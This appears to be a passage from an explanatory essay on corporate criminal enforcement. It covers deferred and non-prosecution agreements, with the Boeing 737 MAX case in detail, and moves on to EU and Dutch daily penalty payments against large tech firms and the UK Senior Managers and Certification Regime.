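1. Prosecutors file a criminal charge in court, together with the agreement.
2. The company signs a statement of facts that admits the crime, and promises not to contradict it in public.
3. The company pays a penalty and sometimes compensates its victims.
4. For a fixed term, often three years, it has to run a compliance programme, cooperate with investigators and report new violations. Some agreements also make it pay an outside monitor, who reports to the prosecutors.
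5. At the end of the term, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge if they think the company has kept its promises. If they think it has not, they can take it to trial and use the signed admission as evidence.

A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) has similar terms, but it is normally a letter in which prosecutors promise not to file a charge, so no judge is involved. Judges have little say over DPAs either. In a 2016 case about the Dutch aerospace company Fokker, a federal appeals court ruled that a judge can't reject a DPA for being too lenient. Prosecutors also usually have sole discretion to decide whether a company has broken its agreement.

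The threat of a conviction, like the threat of a fine, deters a firm only to the extent that prosecutors are likely to carry it out. The firm's signed admission would make a conviction likely at trial, so the main doubt is whether prosecutors would notice a breach and choose to go to trial.

### Arthur Andersen and the fear of destroying a company

US prosecutors rarely made such agreements with companies before 2002. That March they charged Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with obstructing justice, because its staff had shredded documents about the failed energy company Enron. Clients left within weeks, and a jury convicted the firm in June. The court fined it only $500,000, but by then it had stopped auditing listed companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because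 the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

In January 2003 the Justice Department issued guidance that allowed prosecutors to consider settlements without conviction for companies that cooperated. Within a few years, the number of these agreements rose from a handful a year to several dozen.

Andersen's collapse is weak evidence that a conviction would destroy other companies, because an auditor depends on clients and investors trusting its audits, and a convicted auditor cannot audit listed companies in the United States. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff examined listed companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. However, prosecutors may have spared the most fragile companies, which would make conviction look safer than it is.

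### HSBC and "too big to jail"

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its US subsidiary, and that it had handled payments that broke US sanctions. It paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted a five-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) with a monitor.

Lanny Breuer defended the decision by citing the harm a prosecution might have done to the bank's employees and the financial system. Three months later, Eric Holder told a Senate committee that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. Critics called HSBC "too big to jail". In 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the department's leaders had overruled its money-laundering prosecutors, who wanted to charge the bank. They also reported that the British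 finance minister, George Osborne, had warned US officials about the risk to financial stability.

Later cases suggest that the danger of convicting a large bank was manageable. In 2014 two other large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to crimes and went on operating in the United States, as did the banks in the currency cases a year later. Regulators allowed them to keep their licences. But if regulators promise to protect a bank from the effects of a conviction, the bank faces little more than a fine. Authorities may then have to choose between a punishment they consider too risky to impose and one too weak to deter a very large firm.

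### Boeing's deception and the 2021 agreement

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

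Boeing hid information about MCAS to keep down the cost of pilot training. Airlines would find the plane more attractive if their 737 pilots could learn the differences in a few hours on a tablet, without a full-flight simulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had one group that decided whether an aircraft was safe to fly and another that decided how much training pilots needed. In 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS worked only in a sharp turn at high speed. It later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including takeoff and landing speeds, but told only the safety group.

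These facts come from a statement that Boeing signed and attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. The statement also quotes a 2014 email from a Boeing pilot who worried that colleagues would blame him for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars" if the FAA required more than the tablet course. The email shows a financial motive, but the pilot was thinking about his own position, much like the Wells Fargo employees who invented accounts.

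In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the company on the same day. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

Prosecutors and Boeing later agreed that the company had gained $243.6 million from the crime, the same amount as the fine. A fine of that size would have cancelled the expected gain only if Boeing had been certain to be punished, and without the crashes the authorities might never have discovered the deception. The crashes cost Boeing far more than the fine, by common estimates over $20 billion, so a company that had foreseen them would have had ample reason to be honest with the FAA. A larger fine would have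 mattered only if it had made someone at Boeing take the risk more seriously.

The law prosecutors applied allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss. Prosecutors used the gain, which made the maximum $487.2 million. The families used the loss and asked for nearly $25 billion. Since Boeing had already paid half of the prosecutors' maximum, breaking the agreement could add at most another $243.6 million to its fine for the original crime. The remaining threat was a conviction, after which Boeing would probably need waivers to keep working for the Defense Department, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. The US government provided more than a third of Boeing's revenue. But the Pentagon depends on Boeing's aircraft, so the company could reasonably expect to get those waivers.

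### The door plug and the breach

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody was seriously hurt. Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire two days later, as NBC Washington reported, and prosecutors then had six months to review whether the company had complied.

On 14 May prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. They cited its failure to extend its anti-fraud programme to its factories, not the accident itself. Mechanics and inspectors there stamp records to confirm that they have completed each step, and Boeing relies on these records when it certifies to the FAA that an aircraft is fit to fly. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping, and in April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamps at its South Carolina plant.

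The families' lawyers argued that the door plug accident had forced prosecutors to act. That is plausible, because most of the problems dated from before the accident, but prosecutors had not yet begun their final review and might have found the same problems anyway. If the lawyers were right, the threat of prosecution in the DPA had little force until there was a public accident.

Prosecutors told Boeing to plead guilty or go to trial, according to Fortune (2024), and it chose to plead guilty. The terms appear in the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), and the table compares them with the agreements before and after.

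| | DPA, January 2021 | Plea agreement, July 2024 | NPA, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Compensation for families | $500 million | For the court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance, safety and quality | No set amount | $455 million | $455 million |
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Outside check | None | Monitor selected by the government | Consultant selected by Boeing |
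| Term | Three years | Three years of probation | Two years from the consultant's appointment |
| Outcome | Prosecutors found a breach | Judge rejected it | Still running in late 2026 |

### The judge's refusal and the second agreement

In December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement for two main reasons (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). He thought a clause on diversity would lead the government to consider race when it chose the monitor, and he objected that the agreement barred him from making Boeing follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as a condition of probation. He wrote that prosecutors had overseen Boeing for three years and that, if Boeing had broken the DPA, their attempt to ensure compliance had failed.

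The rejection briefly strengthened the threat of prosecution, because O'Connor set a trial for June 2025. But after Donald Trump became president, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026), and in May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing.

News reports put the new deal at $1.1 billion. Of that, $455 million is a required investment that stays within Boeing. According to the plea agreement, which required the same sum, this was about 75% more per year than Boeing spent on compliance in 2024. Spread over three years, that implies that only about $195 million of the investment was extra. Boeing can't deduct the $243.6 million penalty from its taxes or have anyone reimburse it, so it should bear the full amount. The extra investment, the penalty and the $444.5 million for the families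 bring the cost of breaking the DPA to about $880 million before tax, more than three times the 2021 penalty.

The families' fund is the main thing prosecutors gained by giving up the conviction. It gives each victim's estate an equal share, or almost $1.3 million, whereas a judge might have ordered much less, or more, under the plea deal. In return, Boeing avoided a criminal record, probation and a government-selected monitor.

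The department told the court that a jury might acquit Boeing at trial, as another jury had acquitted one of its pilots. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) calls this claim "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Judge O'Connor concluded that the new agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to protect people who fly. He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, since case law does not allow a judge to refuse a dismissal just because he disagrees with the prosecutor about the public interest.

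Refusing to dismiss the charge would have changed little, because the NPA bound the department not to prosecute Boeing for the deception even if the judge denied its motion. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the department had never previously signed such a binding promise before asking a court to dismiss a charge.

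### The families' appeal

Thirty-one families asked a federal appeals court to revive the case (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). They argued that prosecutors had twice violated their legal right to be consulted, in 2021 and 2025. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal.

In December 2023 the court had rejected a challenge to the DPA as premature. On 31 March 2026 it ruled that the challenge was now moot, because Boeing's breach had ended the DPA. It also held that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the NPA in a video call. Cassell called the ruling a "bait-and-switch", and the families had some reason to feel that they could never have objected at the right time. On 22 May the court refused to rehear the case, and its March ruling took effect on 18 June, according to the Justice Department's *United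 States v. The Boeing Company*. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reported that the second fund was then due to begin paying the families.

Boeing remains bound by the NPA, and prosecutors can charge it if they decide it has broken the terms. The families argued that this threat is empty because the time limit for prosecuting the original crime has passed. O'Connor did not settle that question. Even if prosecutors can still bring the charge, Boeing has little reason to expect a trial, because they had a signed confession and a 2025 trial date and still chose not to go to trial.

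### How often do firms with agreements offend again?

Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had already entered into one. Her figure included guilty pleas as well as agreements without conviction. It is a share of resolutions, not of companies with a record, so it does not measure how many companies offend again.

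Suppose 200 companies have a past case, 4,000 similar companies do not, and prosecutors settle 40 cases a year, 15% of them with companies that have a past case. Those six repeat cases give a company with a record a 3% chance of a new case in a given year. The other 34 cases give a company without a record a 0.85% chance. On these invented figures, companies with a record are about three and a half times as likely to have a new case, although 97% of them have none in any one year.

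Even a gap of that size would not show that agreements fail to deter. Lund and Sarin found that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders, and large companies have more chances to offend. Companies under an agreement also have to report violations that others might hide, just as Boeing reported the false stamps. And some second cases concern conduct from before the first agreement. HSBC signed another DPA in January 2018, a month after prosecutors dropped the 2012 charges, and paid $101.5 million over currency trades made in 2010 and 2011.

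Other selection effects make agreements look better than they are. Prosecutors should prefer to offer them to companies that seem willing to reform, and those companies would probably have behaved better anyway. The data also include only the crimes that prosecutors discovered. Brandon Garrett and Jon Ashley built a public registry of federal corporate prosecutions that lists convictions alongside both kinds of agreement, but it can't correct for undetected crimes or for how prosecutors chose between the two.

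A fair test would compare similar companies that committed similar crimes, some convicted and others not. Comparing all convicted companies with all those that received agreements would be misleading, because many convicted companies are small, and some close and can't offend again. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Justice Department had no measure of how well its agreements worked.

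Convictions do not reliably prevent repeat offending either. PG&E was already a convicted company when its power lines started the 2018 wildfire. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping American clients evade tax. In 2025 one of its units pleaded guilty to similar conduct, which had breached the earlier plea agreement. The bank, by then part of UBS, paid about $511 million.

### Does breaking an agreement bring a real consequence?

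Prosecutors defend these agreements as a way to get evidence, cooperation and reform without harming innocent employees and customers. Companies hold most of the records investigators need, and a company that expects a conviction whatever it does has little reason to hand them over. An agreement can also require reforms that a fine would not. Boeing, for example, made its compliance programme more independent during its deferred prosecution agreement and introduced mandatory training on being open with regulators, as prosecutors acknowledged when they explained the breach.

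This defence works only if a company that breaks its promises ends up worse off than if it had kept them. The Justice Department has declared only a few breaches among hundreds of agreements, and the results have varied.

| Company | Original agreement | What followed the breach |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | NPA, 2012, over LIBOR | Guilty plea and $203 million |
| Barclays | NPA, 2012, over LIBOR | $60 million on top of its fine for the currency conspiracy, to which it pleaded guilty |
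| Biomet, a medical device maker | DPA, 2012, over bribery | A second DPA and $17.4 million, with a guilty plea by a subsidiary |
| Ericsson, a telecoms company | DPA, 2019, over bribery | Guilty plea and about $207 million |
| Boeing | DPA, 2021, over the 737 MAX | A guilty plea that the judge rejected, then an NPA |

Ericsson's case comes closest to what the defence requires. Prosecutors took back the discount it had earned for cooperating in 2019 and insisted on a conviction, and the company survived. Biomet and Boeing ended up with new agreements instead. Given this record, a company would expect a breach to cost it money, but not necessarily to lead to a conviction.

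The small number of declared breaches may mean that most companies keep their promises, or that prosecutors seldom look hard for violations. Declaring a breach requires prosecutors to admit that their own supervision did not work and to prepare for a trial they had hoped to avoid.

### Changes in US policy since 2025

In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division eased its terms for companies. A company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage can now expect not to be prosecuted, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as a recent case over similar conduct. A company that narrowly misses those conditions should get a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no monitor and 75% off the bottom of the fine range. The division also decided that agreements should rarely last longer than three years, limited the use and cost of monitors, and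 began reviewing existing agreements to see which it could end early.

Arlen and Kraakman's case for such rewards depends on a heavy penalty for companies that stay silent. If silent companies can also expect a short agreement and a modest fine, they have less reason to report. The new policy keeps some pressure on repeat offenders by treating earlier cases as an aggravating circumstance, but prosecutors still decide how much weight to give those cases.

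### The British version

The United Kingdom has allowed DPAs since 2014, but only for organisations and only with a judge's approval. The judge considers the proposal at a private hearing and again at a final one, and must find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The penalty must be broadly comparable to the fine after a guilty plea. If prosecutors think the company has broken the agreement, they must prove it to the court, which can end the agreement or invite the two sides to propose a remedy.

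Judicial approval does not guarantee a tough outcome. In 2017 the engine maker Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million over bribery in several countries. The judge, Brian Leveson, said that if such serious conduct did not lead to a prosecution, it was hard to see when any company would face one. He approved the agreement anyway, giving weight to the company's extraordinary cooperation and to the harm a conviction could do to its employees and suppliers. Because the early hearings are private, outsiders can't easily tell how often judges persuade prosecutors to toughen or abandon a proposal.

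British judges, however, can block an agreement they believe is not in the public interest. O'Connor believed this of Boeing's second agreement but lacked the power to stop it.

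## Penalties that grow each day until the firm complies

Boeing broke its agreement with prosecutors and still avoided a trial. A periodic penalty payment sets the charge for noncompliance in advance. An authority orders a firm to do something or stop doing it, sets a deadline, and charges a fixed sum for every day or week that the firm is late.

Unlike a fine, a daily payment does not require an estimate of the firm's gain or of its chance of being caught. The authority has already caught the firm, and it can raise the rate if the first one is too low. The payments stop when the firm complies, so the firm decides how much it pays in total.

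### When it pays to hold out

If a forbidden practice earns a firm g a day more than the lawful alternative, and the authority charges d a day, the firm gains g − d from each extra day of refusal. It therefore keeps refusing while g is larger than d. As with a fine, a firm that thinks a court may cancel the payments will count only part of d.

EU law allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in about $1.32 billion a day and makes nearly $690 million of profit, according to Gulf News' *Why billion-dollar fines may not dent Google's dominance*. The maximum would therefore be about $66 million a day, or a little less because the law uses the previous year's turnover and Alphabet is growing. This table shows what 30 more days of refusing to comply would be worth to Alphabet at that rate and at a tenth of it, for three hypothetical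 gains.

| Gain from the practice | Gain per day | 30 days at $66 million a day | 30 days at $6.6 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% of revenue | $3.3 million | Loses $1.9 billion | Loses $99 million |
| 1% of revenue | $13.2 million | Loses $1.6 billion | Gains $198 million |
| 6% of revenue | $79.2 million | Gains $396 million | Gains $2.2 billion |

At the maximum rate, a firm gains from continuing a practice only if the practice adds more than 5% of worldwide revenue to its profit. Daily payments at that rate would exceed the 4% a year gained from unlawful ad targeting in the earlier GDPR example for as long as the targeting continued, not just for one year.

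However, daily penalties do not take away what the firm earned before the deadline. A firm that expected no other penalty could break the rule until an authority ordered it to stop, comply on the last permitted day and keep all the profit, so the authority still needs to fine the past violation.

### Where regulators get the power

The European Commission can charge daily payments, up to the 5% ceiling in each case, to enforce its decisions under general competition law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DMA requires the largest platforms to leave room for rivals, and the DSA requires large platforms to limit risks such as illegal content. Under the DMA, daily payments come on top of fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, or 20% for repeat violations (Orru, 2026, *Google geht gegen EU-Anforderungen zu Android-KI-Zugang vor*).

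The Commission first adopts a decision setting the rate and the date from which the penalty accrues. It sets the total in a later decision, and under competition law it may reduce the full amount if the firm has complied by then.

The GDPR does not provide for daily payments, so data-protection regulators depend on their national laws. National competition authorities also have their own rules. Dutch law, for example, requires an authority to cap the total payment in advance.

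These are the results in three well-known cases.

| Case | Rate | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, incomplete information | €1.5 million a day | 187 days | €280.5 million |
| Microsoft, unreasonable prices | About €1.8 million a day on average | 488 days | €899 million, later cut to €860 million |
| Apple, Dutch dating apps | €5 million a week | 10 weeks | €50 million, the limit |
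| Meta, targeted advertising in Norway | 1 million kroner a day | Planned for up to 12 weeks | About 81 million kroner, later annulled |

### Microsoft and the argument over compliance

In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give makers of rival server software the information needed to make their products work with Windows. Microsoft supplied some information, but the Commission found it incomplete and set a daily penalty in November 2005, according to Law Gazette's *Applicant software company found to have abused dominant position*. In July 2006 the Commission charged Microsoft for 187 days of delay, the legal news service Out-Law reported.

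The dispute then moved to the price of the information. The European Commission's *Commission imposes €899 million penalty on Microsoft* (2008) records that Microsoft charged rivals unreasonable prices until 22 October 2007. An order to share information "on reasonable terms" leaves plenty of room for such disputes, and each round takes months. The Commission had wanted an independent trustee to assess what Microsoft supplied, but a court annulled that part of the order.

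The average daily penalty was less than 2% of Microsoft's daily revenue, well under the 5% maximum. In 2012 the EU's General Court reduced the total penalty by €39 million because the Commission had allowed Microsoft to keep some restrictions on open-source products until September 2007 (Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced*). The judges kept the reduction small because they thought those restrictions would have had only marginal effects by themselves, according to Courthouse News. Including the original fine, the case cost Microsoft €1.64 billion (The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft fine, $1.1B, upheld in antitrust suit*).

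By the Commission's dates, Microsoft stopped charging unreasonable prices five weeks after it lost its appeal against the 2004 order. That was four months before the 2008 decision, which the law firm King & Wood Mallesons credits with making Microsoft comply and give the information away free of charge. Until it lost the appeal, Microsoft could hope to get its money back, so it could expect to pay less for each day of refusal than the official rate. The timing is consistent with daily payments that worked only once Microsoft was sure it would have to pay them, but also with a company that was always going to wait for the final judgment before obeying.

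### Apple and the €50 million limit

In August 2021 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, ordered Apple to change its terms for dating apps. Those terms required the apps to use Apple's payment system, barred them from mentioning other ways to pay, and charged them a commission of 30%, or 15% for smaller providers. A court suspended the part of the order about commission but upheld the rest. Penalty payments of €5 million a week began in January 2022 and ran until they reached the limit, according to ACM's *Apple changes unfair conditions, allows alternative payments methods in dating apps*.

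Apple offered to allow other payment methods, but only in a separate version of the app for the Dutch market. ACM rejected this condition, and a court later agreed that it was disproportionate because developers would have had to maintain several versions of the same app (Bird & Bird's *A swipe at Apple's power*).

If the total penalty is limited, a firm that has reached the limit pays nothing more for continuing to refuse. The firm therefore compares the limit with everything it can earn by refusing for as long as it likes. If avoiding the Dutch rules was worth just €1 million a week to Apple, it would have recovered the €50 million in less than a year. Apple complied after the payments had stopped growing, when ACM could still have imposed a new order with new payments.

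Dutch dating apps alone were probably not worth €5 million a week to Apple. At a commission of 30%, Apple would have earned that much only if users spent about €870 million a year, or roughly €50 for every person in the Netherlands. The court had also let Apple keep its commission for the time being, so it stood to lose even less. Apple was more likely protecting the same rules in other countries, including Japan and Brazil, which have since pressed it to open up the App Store. A national authority that bases a penalty on its own market can therefore set it far too low to deter a company defending a worldwide policy.

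### Norway's daily penalty for Meta

Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned Meta's targeted advertising in July 2023. When Meta missed the deadline to comply, the regulator announced a fine of 1 million kroner ($97,000) a day from 14 August to 3 November (TechCentral.ie's *Meta faces €89,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads* (2023)). Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the ban and lost in September (JURIST's *Norway court upholds ban on Meta Platforms' behavioral marketing* (2023)).

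The rate came to less than two US cents a day for each of Norway's 5.5 million people. Complying would have saved Meta money only if the banned targeting earned less than that, which is unlikely. Meta's plan to ask users for consent came a week before the regulator announced the payments, so the daily charge can't have prompted it, although the ban itself may have contributed. Tobias Judin of Datatilsynet welcomed the plan but objected that Meta was still using the data unlawfully in the meantime, according to The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023).

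In June 2024 Norway's privacy appeals board annulled the daily penalties against Meta because the law did not authorise them, so Meta owed nothing. Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), the board's annual report, explains that the relevant section of Norwegian law covers only cases that do not cross borders, whereas the regulator, Datatilsynet, had used it to enforce an emergency order in a cross-border case. The ban stayed in force. Nearly every case against a global platform crosses borders, so the ruling left the regulator without daily penalties for the companies most able to ignore a small fine. The board raised the question with the justice ministry in October 2024, during a review of the law.

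### Threats against Apple and Google since 2025

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the DMA and ordered it to let app developers direct customers to offers outside its App Store. Apple relaxed its rules that year and changed them again in August 2026. Under the new terms, Apple takes 26% of sales through its own payment system, 20% if an app uses another payment processor, and 15% if the app links to an outside seller. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), each of Apple's earlier adjustments came with new terms that helped it keep its market position.

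Apple (2026) announced that the changes resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms. The Commission welcomed the changes and said it would monitor the results. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, called Apple's commission on apps sold outside the App Store "junk fees" and warned that the law would become meaningless if the Commission accepted the terms (Reuters' *Apple sets 5% commission for apps outside App Store in European Union*). The new terms took effect more than 17 months after the fine, and the Commission does not appear to have imposed any daily penalties on Apple in that time.

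Google received its first DMA fines, totalling €890 million, in July 2026. The Commission gave it 60 days to stop favouring its own services in search results and to let developers steer customers away from its Play Store, or face daily payments (Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*). By the September deadline, Google had started to change its search results and some of its developer fees, according to SMARTmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*. In mid-October a Commission spokesman said only that talks were continuing (Späthling, *EU macht Ernst*).

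At the maximum rate, those first three weeks after the deadline would have cost Alphabet about $1.4 billion. They cost nothing, because payments start only after a further Commission decision, and several more months of talks without one would cost nothing either. But a threat that works results in no payments, and Google was changing its products. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported in July that the company would probably avoid further fines because regulators were pleased with its progress. The outcome will depend on whether rival services gain anything from the changes. The Commission also has to consider that US President Donald Trump has threatened tariffs over earlier fines on American companies.

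Enforcement of the DSA has also relied on negotiation. By December 2026 the Commission had reached preliminary findings against platforms in 20 cases and fined three companies: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million (inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*). In July the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations. Officials defend this approach by saying they want better services, not penalties for their own sake.

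### Appeals, and harm that compliance cannot undo

A regulator can prevent arguments like Microsoft's by spelling out what compliance means before the deadline. In July 2026 the Commission did this in two decisions on Google, which specify the Android features Google must open to competing AI assistants and the search data it must share, including how to anonymise and price the data. Google appealed and asked the court for interim relief (Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026)). If the court suspends the decisions, Google will not have to comply with them during the suspension, and no daily payments can build up.

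A suspension can last for years. A Dutch court suspended ACM's order on Apple's commission in December 2021, and another court lifted the suspension only in June 2025. Apple then had six weeks to change the commission or face the same penalty of €5 million a week, again up to €50 million. Before any payments began, ACM postponed enforcement until six weeks after a ruling by the highest Dutch administrative court, partly because the European Commission was discussing Apple's fees with the company.

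Courts have a good reason to grant some of these requests. Google argues that the order on search data would force it to share people's private search histories without proper anonymisation. If that is right, winning on appeal would come too late, because nobody could take the data back from the companies that received it.

Late compliance can be useless to the people the order was meant to protect. A software company that failed while Microsoft withheld information would not reopen when Microsoft published it, and cleaning up a water supply does not cure someone who drank PFOA for twenty years. Daily penalties also cannot deter a violation that is over in a day, such as lying to a regulator to get a product approved. This limits what proposed daily penalties for AI developers could achieve once a developer has released a dangerous model. Deterring such violations requires a penalty that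 the firm fears before it acts, so the authority again has to estimate the firm's gain and the chance of detection.

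## Holding senior managers personally accountable

A company pays its fines with its shareholders' money, so a fine costs the managers who chose the conduct only through the shares they own. Suppose a violation adds $2 million to a manager's bonuses, and the manager owns 0.1% of the company. An expected fine of $500 million costs that manager $500,000, which leaves them $1.5 million ahead. The expected fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter them, but a personal sanction would only have to outweigh the $2 million.

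The manager may also have left by the time the company pays. DuPont's largest settlement over PFOA came 33 years after its executives decided to keep using the chemical. A legal practitioner quoted by Global Relay claimed that a board of directors "nods off" when it hears about fines on companies but pays attention when its own members could be fined or banned. British financial regulators have acted on this idea most fully.

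### The British regime, part by part

After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, run it jointly. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works.

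A regulator must approve people before they start in certain top roles, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee. The firm must also divide a list of prescribed responsibilities among these people, including its handling of whistleblowers and its use of outside suppliers.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for, and the firm keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. An investigator can look up who was in charge of a supplier instead of working it out from emails. At Ford, where engineers signed off components and their supervisors then signed them off in turn, nobody could have produced such a map for the Pinto's fuel tank.

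**The duty to take reasonable steps.** If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that job could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take those steps. Parliament originally passed a law requiring managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped that requirement before the regime began.

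The regulators can impose unlimited fines on senior managers and ban them from the industry. A separate 2013 law makes it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors have not yet used it.

Below the senior managers, firms themselves certify each year that staff in other risky roles are fit for their jobs, and nearly all staff must follow basic rules of conduct. A firm that hires a senior manager or certified employee must get references covering the previous six years, so that people with bad records cannot simply move to another bank. Older pay rules require banks to defer part of senior staff's bonuses, which the banks can then cancel or, in some cases, demand back.

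### Few cases and mostly small fines

By 2024 the FCA and PRA had completed only three cases against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, according to JD Supra. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The other two cases were about failures to take reasonable steps. Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, paid £81,620 in 2023 over a move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself was fined about 600 times as much for the same failure. Iain Hunter, the former head of Wyelands Bank, paid about £119,000.

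The heavier penalties have been for misleading the regulator. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley and set his fine at £1.1 million over a letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The same summer, the FCA fined a Mr Alba £1,049,500 and banned him for giving it false information, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Senior Managers* reports. A lie to a regulator is much easier to prove than poor supervision because it leaves a document with the person's name on it.

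Most FCA investigations of senior managers end with no formal action. Since the start of 2022, two had ended in a fine or public censure, 28 without formal action and none in a ban, according to the FCA's *Reference Case Number*, its 2024 reply to a freedom-of-information request. Another 23 were still open. The FCA opened 12 such investigations in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024 (HSF Kramer, 2024).

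Managers probably have most reason to fear a ban. Someone who earns £1 million a year in finance and could earn £200,000 elsewhere loses £800,000 for each year of a ban. Over ten years, at a 10% discount rate, that loss is worth about £4.9 million today, or roughly 40 times Hunter's fine. But a manager who weighs it against a £500,000 bonus will be deterred only if the chance of being banned is above about 10%. Based on the FCA's figures, even a manager already under investigation could reasonably have estimated a lower chance.

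The low success rate doesn't prove that the FCA let guilty managers go, since some of those it investigated will have done nothing wrong. An investigation that lasts for years also burdens people who are eventually cleared, and it can end a career even without a penalty.

### What the official evaluation found

The PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 banks and insurers. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour. In a separate internal survey, about 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

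The PRA was asking firms it regulates about its own policy, which it acknowledged as a reason for caution. The respondents were also describing their impression of the industry rather than counting violations. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample was less than 10% of the firms the PRA regulates. That is a smaller problem, because a well-chosen sample of that size can be good enough.

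The PRA's other evidence is mixed:

- An independent survey of bank employees found that 66% thought their leaders took responsibility when things went wrong, up from 58% in 2016. But the survey covered a growing population of staff, so the two groups are not the same.
- Firms reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's bonus. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to the earlier pay rules.
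- In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. With about 7,850 senior roles, that is one case a year for every 2,200 roles. The PRA itself called the number modest.
- The PRA had never formally rejected an applicant for a senior role. Firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, however, and some may have done so to avoid a refusal.

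The PRA uses the regime mainly to supervise firms, not to punish people. When supervisors find a problem, they increasingly ask the firm to name the senior manager who will fix it. This practice could change behaviour without producing any enforcement cases. A survey is one of the few ways to detect such a change, but respondents could also exaggerate it more easily than other effects.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

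In July 2025 the UK government proposed to halve the cost of complying with the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) confirmed the plan after a consultation that drew 58 responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade associations. Some minor changes took effect in April and July 2026. The larger ones need a new law, and the Financial Services and Markets Bill was still before Parliament in late 2026.

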